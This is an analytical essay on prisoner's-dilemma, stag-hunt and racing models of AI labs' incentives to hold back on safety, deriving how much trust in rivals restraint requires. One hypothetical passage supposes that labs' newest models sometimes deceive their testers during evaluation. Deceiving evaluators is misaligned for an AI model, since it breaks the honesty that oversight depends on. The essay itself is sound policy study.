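# How much trust stag-hunt and prisoner's-dilemma models of AI lab cooperation require

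## What trust means in a game between AI labs

The few companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, usually called AI labs, compete for the same customers, investors and researchers. An old worry is that this competition may lead them to spend too little on safety, although all of them would prefer that none did. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) says that a company may want to compete with safe products but believe it can't, because a less careful rival would reach the market first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the rival lab Anthropic, wrote that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom and make the risks of AI more acute.

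If the worry is right, how careful a lab chooses to be depends partly on how careful it expects the others to be. Game theory is the formal study of choices that depend on one another. In its simplest models of this problem, two labs each choose once, without seeing the other's choice. There are more than two real labs, they choose repeatedly, and they employ people who disagree with management. The models leave out these complications to isolate how sure a lab must be of its rival's restraint before its own restraint makes sense.

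### What holding back can mean

In the model, each lab either races, developing as fast as possible, or holds back, developing at a pace or to a standard that limits danger. Some ways of holding back require much larger sacrifices than others.

The least demanding form of cooperation is meeting a safety standard. OpenAI stresses that developers who cooperate in this sense take precautions but go on competing in everything else. In one of its hypothetical cases, a company has a very accurate image-recognition model that its engineers have not yet evaluated properly in real-world use, and it ships the model anyway for fear of losing a niche. To cooperate, the company would have had to finish the tests first. A lab can also cooperate by delaying the release of a finished system, which costs it some weeks or months of sales while its research continues.

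Slowing the research itself goes further. Amodei asks labs to improve their models' capabilities more slowly, so that work on preventing harm has time to keep up, though he expects progress to seem fast even then. He calls this pacing. The furthest step is a pause, in which capabilities stop advancing.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) put slowing and pausing on a single scale. Each of two firms picks a speed at every moment, from zero (a pause) to one (a race). A safety threshold, which stands for something like the state of safety research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed between zero and one. A firm that has reached the threshold is pacing if it moves at the same speed as the threshold. If the leading firm is already above the threshold, even a full pause leaves some danger until safety catches up, because the dangerous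 systems still exist.

Current proposals mix mild forms of restraint with strong ones. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), lists the principles for legislation in Amodei's follow-up: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside a lab with an employee's access, a limit on how fast AI systems may improve themselves, and pacing. A lab might be nearly certain that its rival will accept an audit but think it very unlikely that the same rival will halt development for six months. So saying that one lab "trusts" another to hold back has no definite meaning until somebody names the act. The loss from being the only lab to hold back also varies, from small for two weeks of extra tests to possibly ruinous for a long pause.

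### Payoffs, best responses and equilibrium

A payoff is a number for how desirable an outcome is to a player, "for whatever reason" (Turocy and von Stengel 2003, *Game Theory*). A lab's payoffs can therefore reflect profit, reputation, fear of a disaster, concern for the public and the wish to be first. Two labs with two choices each can produce four outcomes, and game theorists label one player's payoffs from them T, R, P and S. The table shows these payoffs for one lab, using numbers from an example in *Game Theory*. The rival's payoffs mirror them.

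| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab holds back** | R = 2 | S = 0 |
| **Lab races** | T = 3 | P = 1 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains the letters used for the four payoffs. R is the reward each lab gets when both hold back, T is the temptation to race alone, P is the punishment for both when both race, and S is the "sucker" payoff for holding back alone.

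A lab's best response is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given what its rival does. In the table, if the rival holds back, a lab gets 3 by racing and 2 by holding back. If the rival races, the lab gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is the best response in both cases, which makes it the dominant choice. An equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither lab gains by changing its own choice alone. The only equilibrium here is for both labs to race and get 1 each, although both would get 2 if they both held back. This game, with T > R > P > S, is the prisoner's dilemma.

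Swapping the two highest payoffs, so that R is 3 and T is 2, turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, also called an assurance game. Each lab now does better to hold back if its rival holds back and to race if its rival races. Neither choice is dominant, and the game has two equilibria, joint restraint and joint racing. *The Manhattan Trap (2025)* calls this game a trust dilemma and argues that it describes a race to build superintelligent AI between states, rather than companies, better than the prisoner's dilemma does.

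The letters stand for outcomes and imply no ranking. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment (2026)* sets the payoffs for each round at 2.4 for racing alone (T), 2 for joint racing (P), 1 for joint restraint (R) and 0.6 for restraint while the other player races (S). Racing is dominant, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but both players also prefer joint racing to joint restraint, before counting the risk that builds up over the rounds. This order is called deadlock. Labs in a deadlock have no shared wish to slow down, so the original worry about competition would not apply to them.

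It is hard to establish which of these games real labs are playing, because nobody can observe payoffs directly, and a lab that races does not necessarily prefer racing. Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, rejects the idea that choices define payoffs as conceptually impossible, and considers it misleading to suppose that an experiment could recover payoffs from choices. Joint racing is an equilibrium under both sets of numbers above, so somebody who watches two labs race cannot tell whether each would race regardless or would gladly stop if it expected the other to stop. The answer depends on how much they value joint restraint, which has not happened. Asking them helps only a little, because a lab that wants its rival to slow down has a reason to say it prefers joint restraint whatever its real ranking.

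The payoffs that modellers choose affect how easily labs can cooperate. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms care only about profit and that a disaster hurts them only by ending their profits. They point out that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also counted some of the harm to society.

### Trust as a probability

Trust here means the probability, b, that a lab assigns to its rival holding back. At b = 1 the lab is certain that its rival will hold back, and at b = 0 it is certain that its rival will race. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) uses the word in the same way, but acknowledges that it has other definitions.

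If a lab with belief b holds back, it gets R with probability b and S otherwise, so its expected payoff is bR + (1 − b)S. If it races, its expected payoff is bT + (1 − b)P. In the second set of numbers, R is 3, T is 2, P is 1 and S is 0. With b at 0.6, the lab expects 1.8 from holding back and 1.6 from racing, so it holds back. With b at 0.4, it expects 1.2 from holding back and 1.4 from racing, so it races. The required belief, b*, is the lowest b at which the expected payoff from holding back is at least as high as that from racing.

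How much trust a lab needs depends on the size of the payoffs as well as their order. *Against racing to AGI (2025)*, which criticises the case for racing towards artificial general intelligence, warns against putting much weight on the numbers in its payoff tables beyond their ranking. That is sound advice for judging whether a choice is dominant, which depends only on the ranking. But suppose that holding back alone would all but destroy the lab, so S falls from 0 to −10. The order of the four payoffs stays the same, but a lab with b at 0.6 now expects −2.2 from holding back and 1.6 from racing.

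Economists often define trust as a probability, and a well-known source for this definition is the social scientist Diego Gambetta. The *World Database of Trust* reproduces a passage in which he describes trust as the subjective probability a person assigns to another agent performing a particular action, before the person can monitor that action or even if they never can. This definition doesn't require warmth, so a lab may put b at 0.95 either because it admires the people who run its rival or because a regulator would fine the rival heavily for racing.

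Some researchers think that defining trust as a probability leaves out the most useful part of the idea. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, argue that trust consists of beliefs about another party, including its competence, willingness and motives, and that the probability follows from these beliefs. For example, one rival might want to meet a safety standard but lack the staff to run the tests, while another has the staff but would rather ship. A lab might give both the same b of 0.3. Sharing test methods could help with the first rival but not with the second, which needs a penalty or a better reason to wait. The objection changes little for a lab that has to choose today, because the calculation uses only b and the four payoffs. It matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know where b comes from or how to raise it.

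### Four beliefs that pass under the same name

When people say that one lab trusts another, they often mean a belief other than b. Four such beliefs come up repeatedly, and a lab can hold any of them firmly while its b stays low.

One meaning of trust concerns what the rival wants. For the political scientist Andrew Kydd, quoted in Wheeler (2008), to trust another side is to believe that it would rather return one's cooperation than take advantage of it. In the notation above, that is a belief that the rival's R is higher than its T. A lab's managers may feel sure that their rival would rather see both companies delay their next models than have the market to itself, and still put b at 0.2 because they know that the rival doubts them and expects to be the only one waiting. They may also put b high for a rival that would love to win alone, if it is moving slowly this year because its new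 data centre is late.

Trust also includes the belief that the rival sees the same danger. Suppose two labs run the same test and both find that their newest models sometimes deceive the tester. One treats the result as an early warning, and the other blames an oddly worded prompt. Even if both labs have the same values and want to avoid a disaster, their payoffs differ, because each lab's payoffs include its own estimate of future harm. The first lab can think well of its rival's intentions and still expect it to race. Agreeing about the danger would not guarantee cooperation either, since each lab may conclude that the technology is safer in its own hands.

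Rationality is easy to confuse with reliability. A rational player, in Turocy and von Stengel's definition, always picks the action that leads to the outcome it most prefers, given what it expects the others to do. A lab can fail to do this. For example, it may launch on schedule even though a delay would serve its interests better, because nobody thought to revisit an old release calendar. A rival that knows of this tendency should lower its b.

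In other cases, confidence in a rival's rationality destroys trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a lopsided game that fits two unlike labs. The first does better by racing whatever happens, while the second prefers joint restraint and would hold back if the first did. The second lab knows the first one's payoffs and knows that it is rational, so it expects a race and races too. Had it thought its rival a little less rational, it would have put a higher probability on the rival holding back. In a companion paper on a two-firm research race, Fudenberg and Koh treat beliefs about an opponent's rationality and the speed at which firms can monitor each other as separate influences.

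The last of the four is the belief that monitoring would reveal cheating. A lab might agree to slow down and then train a stronger model for internal use only, which its competitors would learn about months later, when a product appeared. Such concealment makes pacing harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because a firm that breaks the agreement can build a larger lead before its rival responds. But a lab can be confident that cheating would be detected and still doubt that its rival will cooperate. If both labs choose once and simultaneously, detection comes too late to affect either choice, and even labs that deal with each other for years may not respond to the cheating they detect. A lab may also set b high without any way to check, based on its rival's record or on a few people it knows there.

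## Why trust cannot secure restraint in a prisoner's dilemma

A lab in a prisoner's dilemma has no required belief. However sure it is that its rival will hold back, it does better by racing. Racing pays T − R more than holding back if the rival holds back, and P − S more if the rival races. A lab with belief b therefore expects to gain this much by racing:

b(T − R) + (1 − b)(P − S)

T is greater than R and P is greater than S, so both differences are positive, and the whole expression is positive for every b from 0 to 1.

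If T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, a lab expects to gain 2b + (1 − b) = 1 + b by racing instead of holding back, where b is the probability it assigns to its rival holding back. This gain is 1 if the lab is certain its rival will race, 1.5 at b = 0.5, and 2 if it is certain its rival will hold back. With these payoffs, more trust makes racing more tempting, because racing gains more against a rival that holds back.

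In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, by contrast, the gain is 2 − b, which shrinks as trust grows but is still 1 when the lab has complete trust. Meetings between executives, published safety plans and a good record may raise b, but they cannot make the gain negative.

### Changing the payoffs

If the labs choose only once, they will hold back only if the payoffs change. Liability for harm, regulation and enforceable contracts can all change the payoffs, but the effect depends on the size and form of the penalty. Suppose a regulator fines a lab for racing, whatever its rival does. In the example above, a fine of more than 2 makes holding back the dominant choice. Trust is still irrelevant, because the lab would hold back even if it were sure that its rival would race. With a fine of 1.5, the gain from racing becomes b − 0.5, so a lab holds back if it expects its rival to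 race, and races if it expects its rival to hold back.

Suppose two labs sign a contract under which a lab that races alone pays damages of 2.5. If the money goes to a charity, T falls to 2.5, below R, and the other payoffs stay the same. Joint restraint is then an equilibrium, but so is joint racing, so the labs are in a stag hunt, where b matters. If the money goes to the lab that held back, S also rises from 0 to 2.5, and holding back becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. In both cases, the labs must believe that a court would enforce the contract, which is a different belief from b.

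### Trading safety for speed

Real labs choose among many levels of caution. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of that choice. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability equal to its safety level s and otherwise ends in a disaster for everyone.

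Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Skill decides the race when μ is high, but a team can overtake its rivals by cutting safety when μ is low.

If two teams have e and μ both at 1, and neither knows its own or its rival's capability, then choosing full safety gives each an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team then cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to about 0.6 and its expected payoff to 0.54. A team therefore gains by cutting safety even when it is certain that its rival will choose full safety. The other team has the same reason to cut. In equilibrium, both choose a safety level of 0.5 and each expects 0.25, half of what they would expect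 if both chose full safety.

With n teams, the equilibrium safety level in this case is μ/(en), capped at 1 (full safety), where μ measures how much skill counts and e is the teams' enmity. If μ and e are both 1, five teams would choose a safety level of 0.2, which makes a disaster 80% likely. Two teams with the same μ but an enmity of 0.5 would both choose full safety. The model therefore resembles a prisoner's dilemma only when enmity is high, there are many teams, or skill counts for little.

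Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that knowing more about capability can also increase the danger. For two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2, their formulas give no risk of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability, a 33% risk if each team knows only its own, and a 42% risk if everybody knows both. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks when that capability is low, but a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When both capabilities are public, the leader takes risks whenever the other team is close behind, and a close race is more likely than one in which both teams are weak.

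More information can lower the risk. With both e and μ at 0.5, the risk is 67% if capabilities are public and 78% if they are private. Adding teams can also help when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because a larger field makes a weak and reckless winner less likely.

None of this information is about trust in the sense of b. A lab can learn from test scores that its rival is three weeks behind without learning anything about whether the rival would hold back. If the lab then cuts its own safety work, better information has made the race more dangerous.

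Enmity is a payoff, so a contract can change it. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add a promise by every firm to donate part of any enormous profit to good causes. Losing is then less bad, because some of the winner's money goes to things the losers also value. Suppose firms pledge half the prize and consider the donations 40% as bad as a disaster. An enmity of 0.8 then has the same effect as one of 0.5. If all capabilities are public and the leader is ahead by 0.4, its safety level rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The pledge would take effect only once every competitor had signed. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the winner might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

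### Luck and the number of rivals

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. A number called decisiveness sets how reliably the better performance wins. A state that leads by 0.1 wins about 52% of the time if decisiveness is 1, and 88% of the time if it is 20. When decisiveness is low, cutting safety barely improves a state's chance of winning, so states are more careful.

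Luck also affects whether public knowledge of capabilities makes a race more dangerous. When capabilities are public, two states can learn that they are close, which makes them race harder, or that they are far apart, which lets both relax. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is more dangerous than secrecy only if decisiveness is high. Their example of harmful secrecy is the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, so the United States believed it was behind and built missiles quickly, reaching 40 by 1961, when the Soviet Union had 4.

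*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) in which each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. If the industry's total resources stay fixed, splitting them among more firms moves a larger share to speed and raises the risk of catastrophe. Beyond a critical number of firms, they all keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that they do so because a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

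In the same model, if one firm can credibly commit to going more slowly, its competitors slow down somewhat too. Restraint is therefore more achievable than in the two-choice prisoner's dilemma, where a rival's best response to restraint is still to race.

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) had earlier reached the opposite conclusion about the number of players. In its model, the chance of a catastrophe depends only on the least restrained player, and a player's chance of winning depends on its strength relative to everyone else's. When there are many rivals, a slightly stronger technology is less likely to change who wins. With N players, the benefit of loosening restraint is proportional to (N − 1)/N², which is 0.25 for two players and 0.16 for five. If the prize is small compared with the catastrophe, the race is most reckless with two players. So whether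 a merger between labs would make the race safer depends on how speed, risk and the chance of winning are connected, and nobody has measured that for real labs.

Trust can also play some role in Polborn's model, because several levels of recklessness can be equilibria. A player more careful than the most reckless one loses strength without making anyone safer, so all players match the same level. But if a small technical lead is decisive enough, trust can no longer help, because maximum recklessness is the only equilibrium, even if every player values victory very little compared with survival.

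### Deadlock

Trust also makes no difference in a deadlock, where both labs prefer joint racing to joint restraint. Raising P from 1 to 4 in the first example creates a deadlock. The gain from racing becomes 4 − 2b, which is positive for every b. Joint racing is then better for both labs, but the public may still be worse off because the payoffs include only the labs' own interests.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* describes how a deadlock could arise when the risk of disaster is low. If each side has an even chance of winning, victory is worth 10 and defeat is worth -4, then joint racing is worth 3 on average, compared with 0 if nobody builds, so both prefer to race. A strong favourite can also be in a deadlock while its weaker rival is in a prisoner's dilemma. The leading lab would then refuse a joint pause that the lab behind it would accept.

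People who count any delay in AI as a loss come closest to this view. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued in 2023 that slowing AI down would cost lives. Hunter Ash, whom *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes at length, is harder to place. Ash claims to be about as far from an "AI safetyist" as possible, which suggests a deadlock. But Ash also argues that nobody could leave the race even if they wanted to, the usual argument for a prisoner's dilemma.

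Government policy is also hard to classify. Arbel and Tokson (2026) note in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan was titled "Winning the Race" and called for removing barriers to innovation. A government might write such a plan in either game, because racing is its best response in both.

### The case for a prisoner's dilemma

The argument that AI developers are in a prisoner's dilemma needs four premises:

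1. Racing while the rival holds back is better than joint restraint (T > R).
2. Racing against a rival that races is better than holding back alone (P > S).
3. Joint restraint is better than joint racing (R > P).
4. Nobody can enforce an agreement or punish a breach in time.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a version of this argument about the United States and China in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024). He expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to give its owner a decisive military advantage. He compares this to the Gulf War of 1991, in which a coalition with a 20-to-30-year technological lead defeated the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. He thinks a lead of a year or two in superintelligence could matter as much, and possibly a lead of months. An advantage that large would make it very valuable to win alone and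 disastrous to be the only side holding back.

He also thinks a close race would be the most dangerous kind, because neither side could slow down for safety without risking falling behind. So he is not describing a deadlock. But he considers a treaty unstable, since either side could start a secret crash programme and be far ahead before the other responded. He thinks arms control worked in the 1980s because both superpowers kept thousands of nuclear weapons, so a side that cheated by building more could not have overwhelmed the other.

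Between companies, the premise about enforcement is weaker. Labs in the same country share courts and a legislature, which could impose the fines and damages described above. In a commercial market, holding back alone may also not always be worse than joining the race. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that firms may delay entering to learn from their rivals' experiments.

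Aschenbrenner gives two reasons why a treaty would fail: the incentive to break out, and the fear that others will act on that incentive. Fear alone doesn't make the situation a prisoner's dilemma, because a lab in a stag hunt also races if it expects its rival to race. A worse defeat lowers S, the payoff for holding back while the rival races, but it doesn't affect whether racing against a restrained rival (T) is better than mutual restraint (R). *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* makes this point against Ash, who stresses how helpless the losing side would be.

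The argument therefore holds only if winning alone is better for the racer than joint restraint, even after counting the risk of a disaster that would strike the racer too. Aschenbrenner's best support for this premise is that a country with a two-year lead could spend some of that time on safety, which would make winning alone less dangerous than winning a close race. This is plausible if the leader does slow down and the extra months are enough to solve the safety problems. But joint restraint would also provide time for safety, and the prize for winning must still be worth whatever danger remains. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) states that the game is a prisoner's dilemma only while the expected gain from a head start exceeds the expected loss from the shared disaster.

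## How sure of its rival a lab must be in a stag hunt

If a lab would rather share restraint than win alone, it is in a stag hunt, and trust starts to matter. The name comes from a story in Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* (1754). Men hunting a deer all understand that each must stay at his post. But if a hare passes within reach of one of them, he chases it and cares little that the others will lose the deer.

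In *The Stag Hunt*, Skyrms (2001) assigns payoffs to two hunters' choices. A hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does, a share of the stag is worth 4, and hunting the stag alone is worth 0. A hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to hunt either animal expects 2 from the stag and 3 from the hare, so he hunts the hare, although both would prefer to share the stag.

For AI labs, R is the highest of the four payoffs, and P is higher than S. T can be higher or lower than P. The two are equal in the hunting example, but T is probably higher for labs, because a lab that races alone has less competition.

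### The required belief

A lab with belief b should hold back if it expects at least as much from doing so as from racing:

bR + (1 − b)S ≥ bT + (1 − b)P

Putting the terms in b on the left and the terms in 1 − b on the right gives:

b(R − T) ≥ (1 − b)(P − S)

R − T is what a lab loses by racing against a rival that holds back. P − S is what it loses by holding back against a rival that races. Multiplying out the right-hand side and collecting the terms in b gives:

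b[(R − T) + (P − S)] ≥ P − S

Both differences are positive in a stag hunt, so a lab can divide by their sum to find the required belief:

b* = (P − S) / [(R − T) + (P − S)]

Suppose R = 10, T = 8, P = 5 and S = 1. If its rival holds back, the lab gets 2 less by racing than by holding back. If its rival races, the lab gets 4 less by holding back than by racing. Holding back is therefore the better choice only if the lab's probability b that its rival will hold back is above 4/(2 + 4), or two thirds. At two thirds, it expects 7 from either choice. At b = 0.8, it expects 8.2 from holding back and 7.4 from racing. At b = 0.6, it expects 6.4 from holding back and 6.8 from racing.

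The next table changes one payoff at a time.

| Change | R − T | P − S | b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 4 | 67% |
| R rises from 10 to 12 | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| T rises from 8 to 9 | 1 | 4 | 80% |
| P falls from 5 to 3 | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| S falls from 1 to −5 | 2 | 10 | 83% |

A lab needs less trust in its rival if joint restraint becomes more valuable or joint racing becomes worse, and more if racing alone becomes more valuable or holding back alone becomes worse. As the payoff from racing alone (T) approaches the payoff from joint restraint (R), the lab must be close to 100% sure that its rival will hold back. Once T exceeds R, the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

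The formula has no separate term for R − P, the gap between joint restraint and joint racing. If P falls from 5 to 1 and S from 1 to −3, the gap grows from 5 to 9, but b* is still two thirds. So a lab can truthfully say that a race would be terrible for everyone and still need just as much trust as before.

*The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) gives two examples that differ only in S. In both, R is 1, T is −1 and P is 0. When S is −1, the required belief is one third. When S is −100, it is 98%, so even a very small doubt about the other player can make cooperation a mistake.

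They also point out that players who dislike risk need more confidence than the formula gives. This applies if the payoffs are amounts of money. If the payoffs already reflect how much worse ruin would be than a bad year, they include the lab's dislike of risk, and adding it again would count it twice.

### Why both labs may race when neither wants to

Joint restraint and joint racing are both equilibria, so the payoffs alone don't determine which one the labs will reach. In 1988, the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed two criteria for choosing between equilibria. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it gives every player more than the other does, and in a stag hunt this is always joint restraint. A choice is risk-dominant if it is better when the rival is equally likely to hold back or race. Holding back is therefore risk-dominant only if b* is below one half, that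 is, if R − T is larger than P − S.

In the worked example, the two criteria conflict. A lab that thinks its rival is as likely to hold back as to race (b = 0.5) expects 5.5 from holding back and 6.5 from racing, so racing is risk-dominant even though joint restraint would give each lab 10.

Two labs may know each other's payoffs, and so know that both prefer joint restraint, yet each may still doubt that the other will hold back. If each puts the chance that the other will hold back at 60%, below the required two thirds, both race and get 5. Neither has misjudged the other's wishes or miscalculated. Each then sees its rival racing, which gives it a reason to trust the other less next time.

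Some game theorists think rational players would still reach the better equilibrium. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, trace one argument for this to Thomas Schelling: the players know they would talk each other into cooperating if they could speak, so they can reach the same conclusion without speaking. Van Damme and Carlsson object that this comes close to assuming that the group is rational, when the theory should explain what each individual would do.

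They also offer a bet as a counterexample. A person who accepts the bet wins $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar one, and loses $90,000 if the stranger declines. Declining pays nothing whatever the stranger does, so the person must be at least 90% sure that the stranger will accept. They think many people would hesitate even after talking to the stranger. That seems right, and the worse it is for a lab to be the only one holding back, the more closely its position resembles the bet.

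Harsanyi and Selten ranked payoff dominance above risk dominance, although they knew the justification was questionable. Neither criterion reliably predicts what people do in experiments, but Dal Bó and colleagues found that people cooperate more often when cooperating requires less confidence that the other player will too.

### Five factors and four policies

Askell and colleagues applied this reasoning to AI companies in 2019, when Askell and Brundage worked at OpenAI. In their model, a company cooperates if it maintains an acceptable level of investment in responsible development, which includes testing systems, studying their likely effects on society, and delaying or abandoning those that are too dangerous. A company should cooperate if it expects a higher payoff from cooperating than from defecting, which is the first inequality above in different notation.

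From it they derive five factors that favour cooperation. Each corresponds to one term in the formula.

| Factor | Term | Helpful change | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | b | Rises | b moves towards or past b* |
| Shared upside | R | Rises | b* falls |
| Low exposure | S | Rises | b* falls |
| Low advantage | T | Falls | b* falls |
| Shared downside | P | Falls | b* falls |

One of their footnotes reverses the directions for S and T, but the main text has them right. They also say exposure can be low because a company thinks its cooperation is unlikely to go unreciprocated. In the formula, b already accounts for that likelihood, so a lab that also adjusted S for it would count it twice.

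If a regulator makes racing less profitable for both labs, each needs less trust and also has a reason to expect more restraint from its rival. Askell and colleagues describe virtuous and vicious cycles, in which one company's visible trust or distrust leads the other to respond in kind. But a virtuous cycle can stall. If a lab must be 67% sure that its rival will cooperate before it does the same, going from 30% to 50% sure doesn't change what it does, and a rival that knows this has no reason to become more trusting.

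More trust strengthens the incentive to cooperate in every stag hunt. They say this holds in all games except "anti-coordination" games, in which each player does best by doing the opposite of the other, but it also fails in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, where more trust makes racing more tempting.

Their first policy is to promote accurate beliefs about the opportunities for cooperation. Companies may wrongly think they can ignore safety risks, care too much about their position relative to others, or overestimate how much their interests conflict. Correcting these errors changes the payoffs a lab perceives, and public knowledge that several labs share a concern can raise b. But correcting errors helps cooperation only when the errors favour racing. If a lab learns that its rival wants to win alone, it should trust that rival less.

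The second policy is joint research on problems such as formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification), shared benchmarks and datasets for safety work. If two labs develop a faster way to test their models, careful testing takes each of them less time, which raises S, and each gains less by skipping the tests, which lowers T. Working together also lets each lab see what the other is doing. However, antitrust law may discourage this policy. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) reports concern inside labs that working with competitors could attract antitrust scrutiny, and calls on governments to create specific mechanisms for such collaboration.

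Askell and colleagues also want companies to open more of their work to oversight, for example by explaining release decisions, admitting outside visitors or paying people to find flaws. This can raise b, and it lowers T if others would notice a lab cutting corners. They recommend opening up in stages, so that neither side gains much by cheating at any one stage. Evidence that a rival finishes its safety tests is more useful for building trust than evidence of how strong its next model will be.

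The last policy is to reward high safety standards and penalise low ones. Incentives could include public praise and criticism, subsidies, legal penalties, and early access to the newest computing hardware. In principle, these can improve all five factors at once.

The paper gives the direction of each effect but not its size. It mentions "trust thresholds" without solving for them, and Fudenberg and Koh list it among studies of AI competition that develop no formal model. The formula makes it possible to compare the policies. In the worked example, adding 1 to R or taking 1 from T lowers the required belief from 67% to 57%, while adding 1 to S or taking 1 from P lowers it only to 60%. Whenever b* is above one half, a small change to R or T affects it more than an equal change to S or P. A government should therefore make it less profitable to exploit a careful rival before it compensates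 labs that hold back alone, if the two policies cost the same.

Askell and colleagues acknowledge that real companies can cooperate to different degrees, neglect safety unintentionally, and disagree about whether somebody has broken an agreement. They also assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage. Research on other industries suggests that later entrants often do better, partly because they can learn from the leader's work. If that is true of AI, both T and the trust labs need are lower than labs think.

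### More than one rival

Skyrms quotes David Hume's remark that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, but a thousand people could hardly do so. If everybody must take part, each person has to trust all the others.

Suppose five labs have the payoffs in the worked example, and joint restraint fails if any one of them races. Each lab then needs to be at least two-thirds sure that all four rivals will hold back. If it gives each rival the same probability q of holding back and treats their decisions as independent, q⁴ must be at least 2/3, which means q must be about 90% or higher. Being 80% sure would be enough with one rival, but with four, the chance that all of them hold back is only 41%.

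Risk dominance also becomes harder to achieve as the number of players grows. In van Damme and Carlsson's version of the game, the safe choice yields a fixed payoff, and the risky choice can yield up to 1. If the risky choice yields nothing unless everyone makes it, it is risk-dominant for two players when the safe payoff is below 0.5. For five players, their formula lowers that limit to about 0.28, and the limit approaches zero as more players are added.

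Restraint may not have to be unanimous, however. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026), which studies groups of AI agents, uses a stag hunt that succeeds if at least a fixed number of players join. If there are five labs and each decides independently, a lab that needs three of its four rivals to hold back must be about 71% sure that each one will. If it needs only two, it must be about 49% sure of each.

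These lower figures assume that a lab still prefers to hold back when enough others do. *Be Careful Who You Trust* builds this preference into its payoffs, but a real lab might prefer to race while three careful rivals limit the danger. T would then exceed R for that lab, and it would race however much it trusted the others to hold back.

Cooperation among the leading labs may also be enough if the others are too far behind to catch up during a pause. Suppose two of the four rivals are a year behind and the proposed pause lasts six months. The lab might then need to trust only the two close rivals, and 82% confidence in each would be enough. A longer pause gives the distant labs time to catch up, so it requires trust in more labs.

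In other cases, the harm grows in proportion to the number of rivals that race. *Coordination problems on networks revisited* (2021) models players who play the same two-player game with each of their neighbours. A player should cooperate if the share of neighbours who cooperate is at least b*, given by the same formula. A lab in this position needs to be only two-thirds confident, on average, that each rival will cooperate, however many rivals there are. This model may fit the loss of customers, since each racing competitor takes some of them. It fits a catastrophe less well, because one reckless lab might be enough to cause it.

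The labs' choices are probably not independent either, because the labs face the same laws and read much of the same research. A new regulation or an alarming test result could make them all slow down together. If all four rivals were certain to act alike, a lab would need the same 67% confidence as with a single rival. If there were a 50% chance that a single event would determine all four rivals' choices, and they otherwise chose independently, the lab would need about 84% confidence in each.

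Rivals' choices could also be negatively related, for instance if one lab sees the others' restraint as its chance to take the lead. In the worst case, 92% confidence in each of four rivals still gives a 68% chance that all will hold back, compared with about 72% if their choices are independent. The usual assumption of independence is therefore close to the most pessimistic one.

One influential player can create a strong correlation. Skyrms describes a group in which everyone deals with one central figure, who changes strategy much less often than the others. If all are hunting hare and the central figure switches to deer, the rest will probably follow within two rounds, and they will switch back just as quickly if the central figure does. A dominant lab whose pace the others match could have a similar effect, and its rivals would then need to trust it more than one another.

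All these calculations assume that payoffs stay the same as the number of labs changes, but in practice they probably won't. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), adding labs changes how hard each one races. Each lab may devote a smaller share of its computing power to research, but the total risk still rises in the cases the paper calibrates. A new competitor can therefore change how sure each lab must be of its rivals, as well as giving it one more rival to trust.

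## How the risk of disaster decides which game labs are playing

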